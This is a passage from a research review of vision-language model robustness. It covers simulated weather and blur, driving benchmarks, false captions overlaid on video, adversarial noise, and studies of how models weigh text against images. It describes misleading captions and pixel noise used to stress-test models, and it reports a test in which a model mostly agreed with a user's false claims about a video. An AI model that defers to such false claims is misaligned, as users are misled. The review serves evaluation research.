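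*EgoNight*, a benchmark of first-person video, provides this kind of paired footage for darkness. It matches day and night versions of the same scenes and actions, some rendered by computer and some filmed, and reports clear gaps in performance between the two.

For weather, the closest evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models on street scenes with ImageNet-C's corruptions and on photographs of similar places in real bad weather. Models' average scores under the simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on the real photographs. The match depended on the condition:

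| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute on average, but not for every condition. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures brighter. The result for fog is more worrying, since artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

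Even realistic-looking simulations may not be a good substitute for naturally poor footage. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of vision-language models accepted 93.3% of pictures with AI-generated rain as rainy, the same rate as for real photographs of rain. The edited pictures' feature vectors still differed from those of real ones, partly because the edited pictures started as clear-day scenes. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, tunes the strength of its simulated rain and snow to match real photographs, but according to its documentation, this doesn't test whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

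GRAPE-Bench simulates falling snow but not snow on the ground, so lane markings that real snow would bury stay visible.

### Difficulty and relevance to safety

A wrong answer about a red light matters more to a driver than a miscounted queue. He, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rate all 1,716 real-set questions for safety relevance, from 0 to 100, to see whether the harder questions are also more important. The average rating fell from 73.0 at Level 1 to 64.9 at Level 2 and 51.5 at Level 3. The question about the queue, which 90% of the models got wrong, was rated 38.

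Claude saw only the questions and options, not the videos. GPT-6 Sol rated the same text and gave higher scores, but ranked the items in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The ratings are therefore consistent, but both models may share the same misconceptions about driving, and the paper reports no human ratings.

The pattern also depends on which questions the annotators wrote. More than half of the counting questions are at Level 3, which probably lowers that level's average safety-relevance rating. But Level 3 also has 33 of the 70 questions about hazards and risks, compared with 14 at Level 1. The harder questions in this benchmark therefore shouldn't be ignored, even though they are less relevant to safety on average.

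A model with higher overall accuracy can be weaker on basic judgments. Kimi K3 scores higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the real set, 85.4% to 83.2%, but lower at Level 1, 86.7% to 89.5%. The Level 1 gap is 16 questions out of 572, which could be due to chance.

He, Zhang and colleagues added an adjustable vector to the internal activations of Qwen3.5-9B, without changing the model itself, and trained the vector to favor either Level 1 or Level 3. On simulated driving clips, moving from the Level 3 extreme to the Level 1 extreme raised Level 1 accuracy from 81.4% to 88.4% and lowered Level 3 accuracy from 69.8% to 64.3%. Overall accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 78.8%. The test had only 129 questions per level, and the effect was smaller on real footage, where Level 1 accuracy rose 2.7 points and Level 3 accuracy fell 1.2 points.

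In simulated rain, the models also lose more points on basic judgments, an average of 12.2 at Level 1 compared with 7.0 at Level 3, mostly because their Level 1 scores start higher. After a correction for guessing, they lose about 20% of the answers they knew at Level 1 and 19% at Level 3. In simulated snow, the corrected losses still differ, at about 24% and 18%.

ObsDriveBench tests separately whether a model recognises that a situation is dangerous and whether it can tell where the danger is. GPT-5 chose the right cautious action 92% of the time, but identified the main risk only 53% of the time and judged the safety of a planned path correctly 54% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 100%, 68% and 72%. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that models know they should be careful without understanding what is risky. But a model that always picked the most cautious option would probably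 also score well on caution, so the high scores may not show even that models know when to be careful. Gemini's lead is also suspect, because Yan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to refine the questions and some of the underlying labels, although people checked the final questions.

### Plausible answers without a picture

Default answers are a bigger problem in DriveBench, an older benchmark of simulated damage. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on questions about driving scenes, using clean pictures, 15 kinds of corrupted pictures and completely black pictures. Corruption clearly lowered people's accuracy but barely affected most models.

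Tests with black pictures show why that isn't a sign of robustness. On three-option questions about what objects in the scene were doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the real picture and 59.5% with a black one. People scored 93.3% with the real picture. Seven models have published results on this task. With black pictures, the scores of four changed by no more than 2.5 points, while the other three lost 20 to 37 points.

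Much of the guessing relied on common answers and on clues in the questions' wording. In the dataset Xie and colleagues took their questions from, "going straight" was correct for about 79% of questions about the car's next move. They rebalanced the answers, but the larger LLaVA-1.5 model still answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption. Many questions also named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which can let a model guess which way a vehicle is heading. The written explanations didn't reveal that the models were guessing. GPT-4o's open-ended answers scored about 95% as high without a picture as with one.

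When the question mentioned the damage, such as by referring to a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about eight points on average. Some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer from such a picture, which is reasonable, but DriveBench counts it as an error. The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Training on simulated damage

Models can also train on simulated footage. He, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about simulated clips and kept all real footage for the final test. Accuracy on the real set, averaged over three runs, rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. It improved in every condition, by 2.8 points in fog and up to 5.5 in rain.

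The model may have learned to handle bad weather, or it may just have improved at this type of question through training. Training another copy on the original clips with the same questions would distinguish the two, but the team doesn't report doing this. The second explanation is plausible because nearly three quarters of the clips had no simulated weather and Level 2 accuracy plateaued after about 3,000 questions. The earlier PVRBench experiment is better evidence of learned robustness, since training there helped far more on disturbed video than on clean video.

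Yan and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real driving in good and bad weather. The training changed accuracy only slightly. On DriveBench's simulated rain, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points, depending on the task. On real rain from another dataset, with only the camera as input, it fell from 55.9% to 54.3%. With laser-scanner data added, the trained model scored 1.2 points higher than the untrained model given the same inputs.

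He, Zhang and colleagues varied two of GRAPE-Bench's training settings: the number of passes through the training questions and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

| Learning rate | Passes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| 0.0003 | 2 | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 87.3% | 81.8% |

At the high learning rate, longer training raised accuracy on held-out simulated clips and lowered it on real footage. The 1.7-point rise on simulated clips could be chance, because that score is based on 897 questions. The difference between the last two rows is much harder to dismiss as chance, because those models score almost the same on simulated clips but 6.8 points apart on real footage. A developer who chose among these three models by simulated score would pick the one that does worse on real footage than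 the untrained model.

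## Misleading captions and corrupted supporting text

Rain and blur hide parts of a scene, whereas a false subtitle, such as "closing the door", adds misinformation but leaves the picture clear enough to show that the subtitle is wrong. A model that is misled by the subtitle therefore had enough visual evidence to answer correctly.

### Four kinds of corrupted evidence

A model can handle irrelevant text simply by ignoring it. Yang and colleagues made garbled subtitles by swapping, deleting and inserting characters in correct transcripts and shifting the timing, so the subtitles are still mostly true. Plausible false statements are harder to handle because they give a wrong answer to the question. A language model wrote INFACT's false captions to fit each question and contradict its correct answer.

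The fourth kind, adversarial noise, changes only pixels and adds no text. Whether it belongs with evidence corruption depends on the purpose of the test. For security testing, it can be grouped with false captions, since both can be deliberate attacks. For a test of how models weigh conflicting evidence, it fits better with visual degradation, because it contains no claim for a model to accept or reject. INFACT's results for adversarial noise also resemble those for degradation, with the 12 open models keeping 76–77% of their correct answers under adversarial noise and 76–79% under motion blur.

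### INFACT's results by operator

The table shows resist rates for the three operators.

| Operator | Half of benchmark | Open models, average | Open models, range | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled subtitles | Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Garbled subtitles | Factuality | 0.94 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial noise | Faithfulness | 0.76 | 0.63–0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
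| Adversarial noise | Factuality | 0.77 | 0.67–0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Injected captions | Faithfulness | 0.68 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Injected captions | Factuality | 0.60 | 0.52–0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Garbled subtitles have little effect, and only ShareGPT4Video-8B has resist rates below 0.9. But the subtitles come from correct transcripts, so a model that can understand them despite the typos loses little by trusting them. Clips without speech presumably have nothing to transcribe, so the operator may hardly change those clips.

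Injected captions do the most harm, especially on factuality questions, possibly because a model can't disprove a caption about a city or a date from the footage alone. If a model can't identify where a street is from the footage, it may treat a caption naming Phoenix as useful information.

Yang and colleagues conclude that evidence corruption harms models more than visual degradation does. The averages support this for 13 of the 14 models on factuality questions, with Gemini 3 Flash tied, but for only six models on faithfulness questions. Four of the faithfulness gaps are smaller than one point, and a three-point error in the doubtful compression results would be enough to reverse any of them.

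The count also depends on how adversarial noise is classified. If it counts as visual degradation, the claim holds for 12 models on factuality but only two on faithfulness. The claim holds more widely for injected captions alone, which did more harm than the average visual degradation to all 14 models on factuality and to 13 on faithfulness. The average for evidence corruption hides this because it combines the most harmful operator with the least harmful one.

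### Two flaws in the design

INFACT's four-to-one mix of irrelevant and false captions could dilute the effect of the false ones. Suppose each video received only one kind, so that a fifth of the videos had a false caption. If irrelevant captions did as little harm as garbled subtitles and every false caption succeeded, the resist rate would be

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0 \approx 0.75.$$

Every open model scores lower than that in both halves of the benchmark. Either irrelevant sentences alone harm performance considerably, or most videos contain a false statement among the irrelevant ones. Separate resist rates for the two kinds of caption would show which is true, but Yang and colleagues report only the combined rate.

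The other flaw is that the team computed the adversarial noise using the vision encoders of two models it then tested, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, along with a third encoder. The noise is therefore tailored to those two models, while the results for the other 12 show whether noise computed for one encoder also disrupts another.

This is unfair in principle, but it explains little of the ranking. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the average open model, with resist rates of 0.68 and 0.71, while InternVL3-8B was close to the average, with 0.78 and 0.74. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest score in both halves, although the team did not use it to compute the noise.

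### Overlaid text that contradicts or agrees

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests false captions but not irrelevant ones. Its benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples built from the videos and questions of three datasets. Each sample has text that contradicts the footage, text that agrees with it or no added text. Any added text appears on every frame. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false text and people checked it. In one clip, a baby elephant chases some ducks and falls over, but the overlay reads "Jumps in water chasing ducks", which matches one of the wrong answer options.

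If the test included no captions that matched the video, a model could do well by treating all captions as unreliable. False captions would even help a model that always rejected the caption's answer, since ruling out one of four options raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 25% to 33%. When the caption was accurate, the same model would be wrong every time. Most captions in ordinary videos are accurate, so a useful model needs to read them and notice when they don't match the picture.

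The benchmark's resistance rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the text contradicts the footage. Unlike INFACT's resist rate, it includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so a weak model can score badly without following any captions. The table shows this rate by source dataset.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | Video-MME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
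| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, modified and retrained | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% |

The paper's other measures imply that Qwen3-VL-8B answers about 87% of LLaVA-Video questions correctly without added text, 99% with agreeing text and 28% with contradictory text, so low clean accuracy does not explain its scores. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are about 74%, 73% and 73%. The overlays seem to have little effect on the model's answers to these questions, whether the text is right or wrong. On TemporalBench, however, false text lowers Gemini's accuracy by 15 points.

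If VisualTextTrap's clean and contradictory scores cover the same questions, at most 32% of Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers stayed correct when the false text was added. With INFACT's injected captions, 61–72% stayed correct. The two benchmarks use different questions, but VisualTextTrap's text is always on screen and has no irrelevant sentences around it, so the gap suggests that INFACT's mixture of false and irrelevant text weakens the effect of the false captions.

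The table's LLaVA-Video scores can't be right for the two largest open models, which appear much more resistant to false text than the small ones. Qwen3-VL-235B is listed as answering 50.2% of the questions correctly and choosing the false text's answer on 60.1%, which adds up to more than 100%. Qi and colleagues also report its loss of accuracy both in percentage points and as a share of its clean accuracy, and those two figures imply that it answered only about 33% correctly. The same calculation gives about 30% for InternVL3.5-241B. Qwen3-VL-235B is almost 30 times larger than Qwen3-VL-8B but may be only slightly better at resisting false text on LLaVA-Video.

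Each contradictory overlay has a level of conflict from 1 to 5:

| Level | Relation of the text to the footage |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions a side detail without denying the correct answer |
| 2 | Attributes an action or state to the wrong person or object |
| 3 | Gives the right object a wrong property, such as its color |
| 4 | Describes something incompatible, such as "on the floor" for "on the table" |
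| 5 | Reverses the answer, such as "left" for "right" |

Stronger contradictions don't consistently mislead models more. Between weak and strong conflicts, the share of Qwen3-VL-30B's errors that matched the overlay rose by 39% on Video-MME but only 3% on TemporalBench, and Gemini's share fell by 32% on LLaVA-Video. The levels of conflict also suit different kinds of question. A reversal is only possible when the answer has an opposite, such as a direction or an order of events, so differences between levels partly reflect differences between the questions.

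The last model in the table of scores is Qwen3-VL-8B with a second encoder for on-screen text and extra components to handle conflicts between text and picture. Qi and colleagues trained it on over 7,000 samples from LLaVA-Video, and it improved much more on that dataset than on Video-MME. It scores slightly higher with agreeing text than with false text, so it has not simply learned to reject captions. Qi and colleagues write that the model keeps its ordinary abilities, but judging from their figures, its accuracy on LLaVA-Video questions without added text fell from 87% before training to about 73–77% after.

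### False text supplied beside the image

Text can also reach a model separately from the picture, as a description, a retrieved document or the code of a web page. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with added text that matched the image, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. GPT-4o wrote the matching and contradictory descriptions so that a reader could answer each question from the text alone. The irrelevant passages came from Wikipedia. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might be wrong.

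The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, for two open models before and after extra training.

| Model | No text | Irrelevant | Matching | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, retrained | 77.5% | 77.3% | 87.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 83.7% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, retrained | 84.2% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 82.7% |

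Irrelevant passages had almost no effect. If the same is true of irrelevant captions in videos, most of INFACT's captioned videos probably contain a false statement.

The effect of false descriptions varied widely by model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, while Claude Sonnet's rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.2%. Three of the models still answered 16–19% of the questions correctly when they received only the false text, so the descriptions were not perfectly misleading.

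Deng and colleagues also calculate a text preference ratio. They select questions that a model answers differently from the image alone and from the text alone, then give it both. The ratio is the number of times the model keeps its text answer, divided by the number of times it keeps either answer. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio with false text was only 29%, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. Many of its answers must have matched neither of the earlier ones, perhaps only because the wording differed. Because the ratio leaves out such answers, it can make a model look less affected than it is.

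The order of the inputs also matters, at least for Phi-3.5, the only model on which the team tested it. The model followed the text more often when the text came before the image, whether the text was matching, false or irrelevant. Testers should therefore report the order they used. The issue doesn't arise in INFACT or VisualTextTrap, where injected captions are part of the picture.

An instruction to focus on the image raised accuracy with false text by only four to six points in the two open models. Training on 1,000 examples with different kinds of text helped much more, as the table shows. But the training also lowered accuracy with matching text by five to six points, a drop that a test with only false text would have missed.

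False statements do less harm when they don't answer the question. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant or contradictory hints to school science questions. For example, they added the claim that the Earth is flat to a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. Adding a hint to questions that had none lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 9.1 points, depending on the model, while adding an unrelated image lowered it by at most 5.9 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that distracting text is generally worse than distracting images. The largest of these losses is still far smaller than LLaVA-NeXT-7B's loss from false descriptions.

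Later work extended the finding from images to video and from text in the prompt to text in the picture. Deng and colleagues found that open models followed false text more than proprietary ones did, and INFACT and VisualTextTrap show the same gap in newer models. Deng and colleagues also found that a larger language model helped, but only up to a point, and the corrected VisualTextTrap figures fit that result. None of these comparisons explains why models follow the text, because accuracy alone can't show the reason.

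### Damaged text, pictures and sound

Text can also be damaged without becoming false, for example when words are missing. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called SCEval for models that take text, pictures and sound together. It has 273 questions and 14 kinds of damage at four strengths. The team applied the damage to one type of input at a time and then to several at once.

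At the highest strength, dropping words, shuffling words and adding visual noise each lowered the 14 models' accuracy by about 11 points on average. Removing or muting part of the sound lowered it by about seven points, and typos by 6.5. Nine of the 14 models scored higher with the heaviest visual noise, the most harmful visual corruption, than with no picture, although Kang and colleagues report that a damaged picture does more harm than no picture.

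Kang and colleagues don't make clear which text they damaged. They write that the question stays fixed, and models still score 48–67% with the text removed, which suggests that the damaged text is a separate passage. But their illustration shows the question and its options as the text input. If the question was damaged, some of the lost accuracy would come from models misreading it.

Damage to several inputs can also make a question unanswerable, so the team had people answer a sample of the damaged items. They then compared how much people's and models' performance dropped on items where the original answer was still valid.

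| Damaged input | People's accuracy | Original answer still valid | Models' extra loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.3% | – |
| Text | 90.5% | 94.7% | 8.9 |
| Picture | 87.3% | 92.4% | 8.8 |
| Sound | 89.6% | 95.1% | 5.5 |
| Text and picture | 80.4% | 88.5% | 8.8 |
| All three | 76.2% | 84.8% | 10.9 |

Damaging the picture as well as the text raises the models' total loss from 10.7 to 12.0 points. People's loss rises by a similar amount, so the models' extra loss compared with people doesn't increase.

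The team tested four models on 29 combinations of damage and reported that each did worst with lightly damaged text and heavy visual noise. Their results support this for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 7.6 points in that condition and 10.2 with all three inputs damaged, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 did about equally badly in both.

All 14 models were less accurate with lightly damaged text and heavy noise than with heavily damaged text and the same noise, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Every model answered the same small set of questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 separate confirmations would be.

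Kang and colleagues also found that combined damage usually lowers scores by less than the sum of the separate losses. Some of this is inevitable, since a model can lose each correct answer only once. But all four models scored higher with heavy damage to both text and picture than with the same damage to the text alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 77.8% with dropped words and image noise but 72.6% with dropped words only. Image noise is very unlikely to have made the text easier to read. The two conditions probably contain somewhat different questions or different random damage, so comparing their scores doesn't show how text and pictures interact.

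## Evidence never registered against evidence overruled

A model that answers "closes" when a clip of a door opening carries the subtitle "closing the door" may have failed in either of two ways. It may never have registered the door's movement, which left the subtitle as its only evidence, or it may have registered the door opening and followed the subtitle anyway. Both failures lower the resist rate equally, but the first requires more frames or a better vision encoder, while the second requires training on how to handle conflicting sources.

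One way to tell these failures apart is to test a model on each source alone and see whether the results predict its answer when the sources conflict. Another is to look for the visual fact in the model's internal activations.

### Predicting the outcome of a conflict

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, took the first approach. They assembled 2,765 conflicts, each with a question, a picture that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. In one, a scanned invoice shows the number 100001, but the passage gives it as 52479. The questions come from DocVQA (scanned documents), VQAv2 (everyday photographs) and RealworldQA (real-world scenes).

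The team blurred the pictures at six levels, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passages with random ones, also at six levels. Crossing the two gives a 6 × 6 grid, so each conflict appears in 36 conditions. In every condition, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other:

$$s_J = \ln P(a_T \mid q, v, t) - \ln P(a_V \mid q, v, t).$$

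Here t is the passage, v is the picture, q is the question, a_T is the answer the text supports and a_V is the answer the picture supports. The score is positive when the model favors the text's answer and negative when it favors the picture's. The team also measured this score with the passage alone (s_T), the picture alone (s_V) and the question alone (π₀). The text evidence, e_T = s_T − π₀, is how far the passage alone moves the model from its starting preference, and e_V = s_V − π₀ is the same for the picture.

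If the model treats text and picture as independent evidence about the answer, Bayes' rule says that it should add these quantities together, giving s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀. Barua and colleagues also allow a model to give each source more or less weight than that:

$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The weights β_T and β_V are the only fitted numbers. They stay fixed for a given model and dataset, while the evidence changes from item to item.

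The team fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted s_J for new conflicts in the other 25. For the four main models, the predictions accounted for 69–86% of the variation in s_J (R²). A rule that simply follows the source the model is more confident about accounted for only 45–61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources. The weights also predicted almost as well as newly fitted ones when pixels were blacked out or passages grew gradually vaguer.

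*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) had already proposed that a model's choice between sources depends on its uncertainty about each and on a built-in preference for one of them. The formula expresses this idea in numbers that researchers can test.

### Following the text while weighting the picture more

Qwen3.5-4B shows why the two parts need separating. On RealworldQA, its weights are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for vision, so a unit of visual evidence counts about one and a half times as much as a unit of text evidence. On clean inputs, however, the average text evidence is 4.768 and the average visual evidence −1.653, with a starting preference of −0.102. For a conflict with these average values,

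$$s_J = 0.477 \times 4.768 + 0.707 \times (-1.653) - 0.102 \approx 1.00.$$

This corresponds to a 73% probability of choosing the text's answer over the picture's. The model usually chooses the text's answer, even though it gives the picture more weight, because the text is much stronger evidence. If it had given both a weight of 0.707, the probability would have been 89%.

On the scanned documents in DocVQA, the same model's weighted evidence is almost balanced, at 2.36 for the text and 2.48 for the picture. A tester might therefore call the model biased towards text after using only RealworldQA, but balanced after using only DocVQA.

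Text evidence was stronger than visual evidence for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues described is largely a response to stronger evidence. Some of the text's strength comes from the design of such tests, in which the passage states its answer outright but the model has to work out the answer from the picture.

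The measurements with one source also help separate the two kinds of failure without looking inside the model. If a model prefers the wrong answer when it has only the picture, misleading text isn't needed to explain the error. Given only the clean picture, the four models preferred the answer it supports in 69–91% of conflicts, depending on the model and dataset. The remaining cases include perception failures and probably some faulty reference answers. INFACT's resist rate excludes most such cases, while VisualTextTrap's resistance rate includes them.

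### Which source deserves trust

Suppose that blur removes all the visual evidence in the example above. With e_V = 0, the formula gives the text's answer a probability of 90%. That seems reasonable, since a person who couldn't make out a traffic light would also rely on a written report of its color. Barua and colleagues therefore treat neither answer as correct. Testers who want to score such conflicts need to specify which source to trust in both the instructions and the answer key. INFACT can fairly treat the video as the authority when it injects captions because the footage is otherwise intact. If a test also added heavy blur, following the caption might be the best a model could do.

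Even a clear picture can be the wrong source to trust. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models everyday objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. Accuracy was 18–56%, compared with 92–96% when the object had its normal color. Their mistake was the opposite of following a false caption, because they relied on the picture when the question called for prior knowledge.

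A model can give one source too little weight even when both deserve some trust. To measure this, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares six models with an ideal observer, which weights each source according to its reliability. The models received two slightly different readings of the same quantity, one in words and one from a picture of a marker and a ruler. All six gave the picture more weight as it became more reliable, but their average weights on it were 0.01 to 0.49, compared with 0.15 to 0.54 for the ideal observer. The two models that read the ruler worst fell furthest below the ideal weights.

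The Bayesian model has no such ideal to compare against. Its weights describe how a multimodal model combines sources, but they don't explain why or show that it combines them well. The evidence comes from small open-weight models and still images. Three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar fits (R² of 0.76 to 0.87), but nobody has shown that the formula holds for leading proprietary models. Applying it also requires access to answer probabilities.

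Another limit is that the score compares only two candidate answers, whereas a model in ordinary use could give a third or point out the conflict. Barua and colleagues partly checked this by letting the models reason before choosing between the two answers, presented as lettered options. They discarded the 20–25% of cases in which the choice changed when they swapped the letters. In the rest, the choice agreed with the sign of s_J 75–82% of the time.

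Some of the weights are also uncertain. For Gemma3-4B on RealworldQA, the ratio of text weight to vision weight is 1.27 when the team fits individual items and 0.95 when it fits the average of each condition. Qwen3.5-4B weights vision more than text under both methods.

### Reading facts from a model's activations

Researchers can also check whether a model has registered a fact by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the fact from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the fact in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

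Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models pictures with false captions, such as a dog labeled "A photo of a cat". They asked either what was in the image or what the caption said, so every question had one correct answer. Accuracy usually fell when the image and caption disagreed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had particular trouble reporting the caption, the opposite of trusting text too much.

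On Pascal VOC, one of the five datasets, the team then trained probes to recover what the picture showed, what the caption said and whether the two agreed. All three kinds of probe were highly accurate in the later layers, and the agreement probes came close to 100%. Information about the picture, the caption and any conflict between them was therefore available to the models even when they gave the wrong answer.

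Hua and colleagues also found that one of Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, seems to direct the model to the requested source. Amplifying this head's output improved answers about both pictures and captions on nearly all the datasets. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the model could not have started using information that was unavailable to it.

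In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between pictures and prior knowledge in ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. When a model called a blue banana yellow, probes could recover the pictured color about as well as when it answered correctly, with average probe confidence differing by less than 0.03. The researchers conclude that the models encode the color but fail to use it in their answers.

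Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that the gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicts a model's success rate, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But they define success as a higher final score for "blue", so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. In another experiment, they replaced activations from the blue banana with those from a yellow one, which changed 60–84% of the answers from the pictured color to the usual one. This confirms that the models use those activations when they answer correctly, but it reveals little about what goes wrong when they don't.

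Adjusting InternVL2's activations in the same way for every picture raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%, which removed nearly a quarter of its errors. The adjustment contained no information about the color in any particular picture, so the model must already have registered the color in the pictures where its answer was corrected.

Lietzow and colleagues traced the influence of prior knowledge to a small part of the network. They took questions about an object's usual color, which the models had answered correctly despite a misleading picture. Disabling 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads made the models switch to the pictured color in 68–96% of cases. Doing so changed at most 7.5% of answers to questions about the color in the picture. In these models, reporting the picture seems to be the default, and a few components are needed to override it with prior knowledge.

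### Damage that doesn't reach the answer

A model's internal features can also show damage that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the main object in Pascal VOC photographs, before and after adding noise, blur or snow. They also trained probes to name the object from the vision encoder's features and from the projector's output. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

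| Model | Encoder features | Projector output | Written answer | Clean accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | −2.8 | −3.6 | +0.2 | 38.0% |
| InstructBLIP | −2.7 | −2.7 | −0.5 | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −6.0 | −6.5 | −2.8 | 90.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −7.6 | −8.4 | −6.8 | 94.1% |

BLIP-2's answers look perfectly robust to corruption because the model made such poor use of its visual features that damage to them hardly mattered. It named just 38% of the objects in clean photographs, while a probe on its encoder could identify 98%. Chandhok and colleagues explain the apparent robustness of all four models' answers this way, but the explanation works less well for LLaVA-NeXT, where most of the damage shows in the answers. Models may therefore look less robust to corruption as they get better at using their visual features. All four models are old, and newer ones may pass even more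 of the damage on to their answers.

The gap between features and answers was larger for fine distinctions. With clean pictures of dogs, a probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder identified 90.4% of the breeds, but the model named only 31.0%. The comparison favors the probe, which had trained on labeled examples of those breeds. However, a probe trained the same way on the language model's output reached only 37.5%, so the information seems to become harder to recover between the encoder and that output.

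A low probe score doesn't prove that information is missing. On questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder scored 50%, while the full model scored 63%. Its language model scored 26% without the picture, so the encoder must have passed on spatial information that the probe missed. Chandhok and colleagues had averaged the features over the whole picture before training the probe, which discards much of the information about where things are.

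### REVEAL and the two kinds of failure in video

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tried to sort video failures into the two kinds in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They evaluated 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, on the five tests in their benchmark, REVEAL. None of these models is still current. The table shows accuracy on a main measure from each test and which kind of failure they consider responsible.

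| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Proposed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a user's false claim about the video | 90% | 79% | 30% | Overruled |
| Answer questions about reordered cooking steps | 95% | 69% | 20% | Overruled |
| Notice disturbances in time, such as shuffled frames | 97% | 31% | 3% | Overruled |
| Combine frames that each show a quarter of the scene | 92% | 8% | 6% | Never registered |
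| Name the camera's movement | 98% | 24% | 15% | Never registered |

For camera movement, chance is about 17%. The paper gives Gemini's average as 20%, but its results for the six directions average 24%.

In the first test, the user claims to have studied the video carefully and asks the model to agree or disagree. Every claim is false, so a model that always disagreed would score 100% without watching the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 30%, which means it usually agreed. Gemini scored 79%, but without a matching set of true claims, we can't tell whether that reflects better vision or a greater readiness to disagree.

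Sethuraman and colleagues claim that, under assertive prompts, several models give near-identical outputs for real videos and random noise, but their detailed measurements cover only Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to its next token when given a real video and when given noise, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.98 when they asked the model what was happening in the video, and 0.10 when they listed the steps of a recipe in the prompt and asked for the last action.

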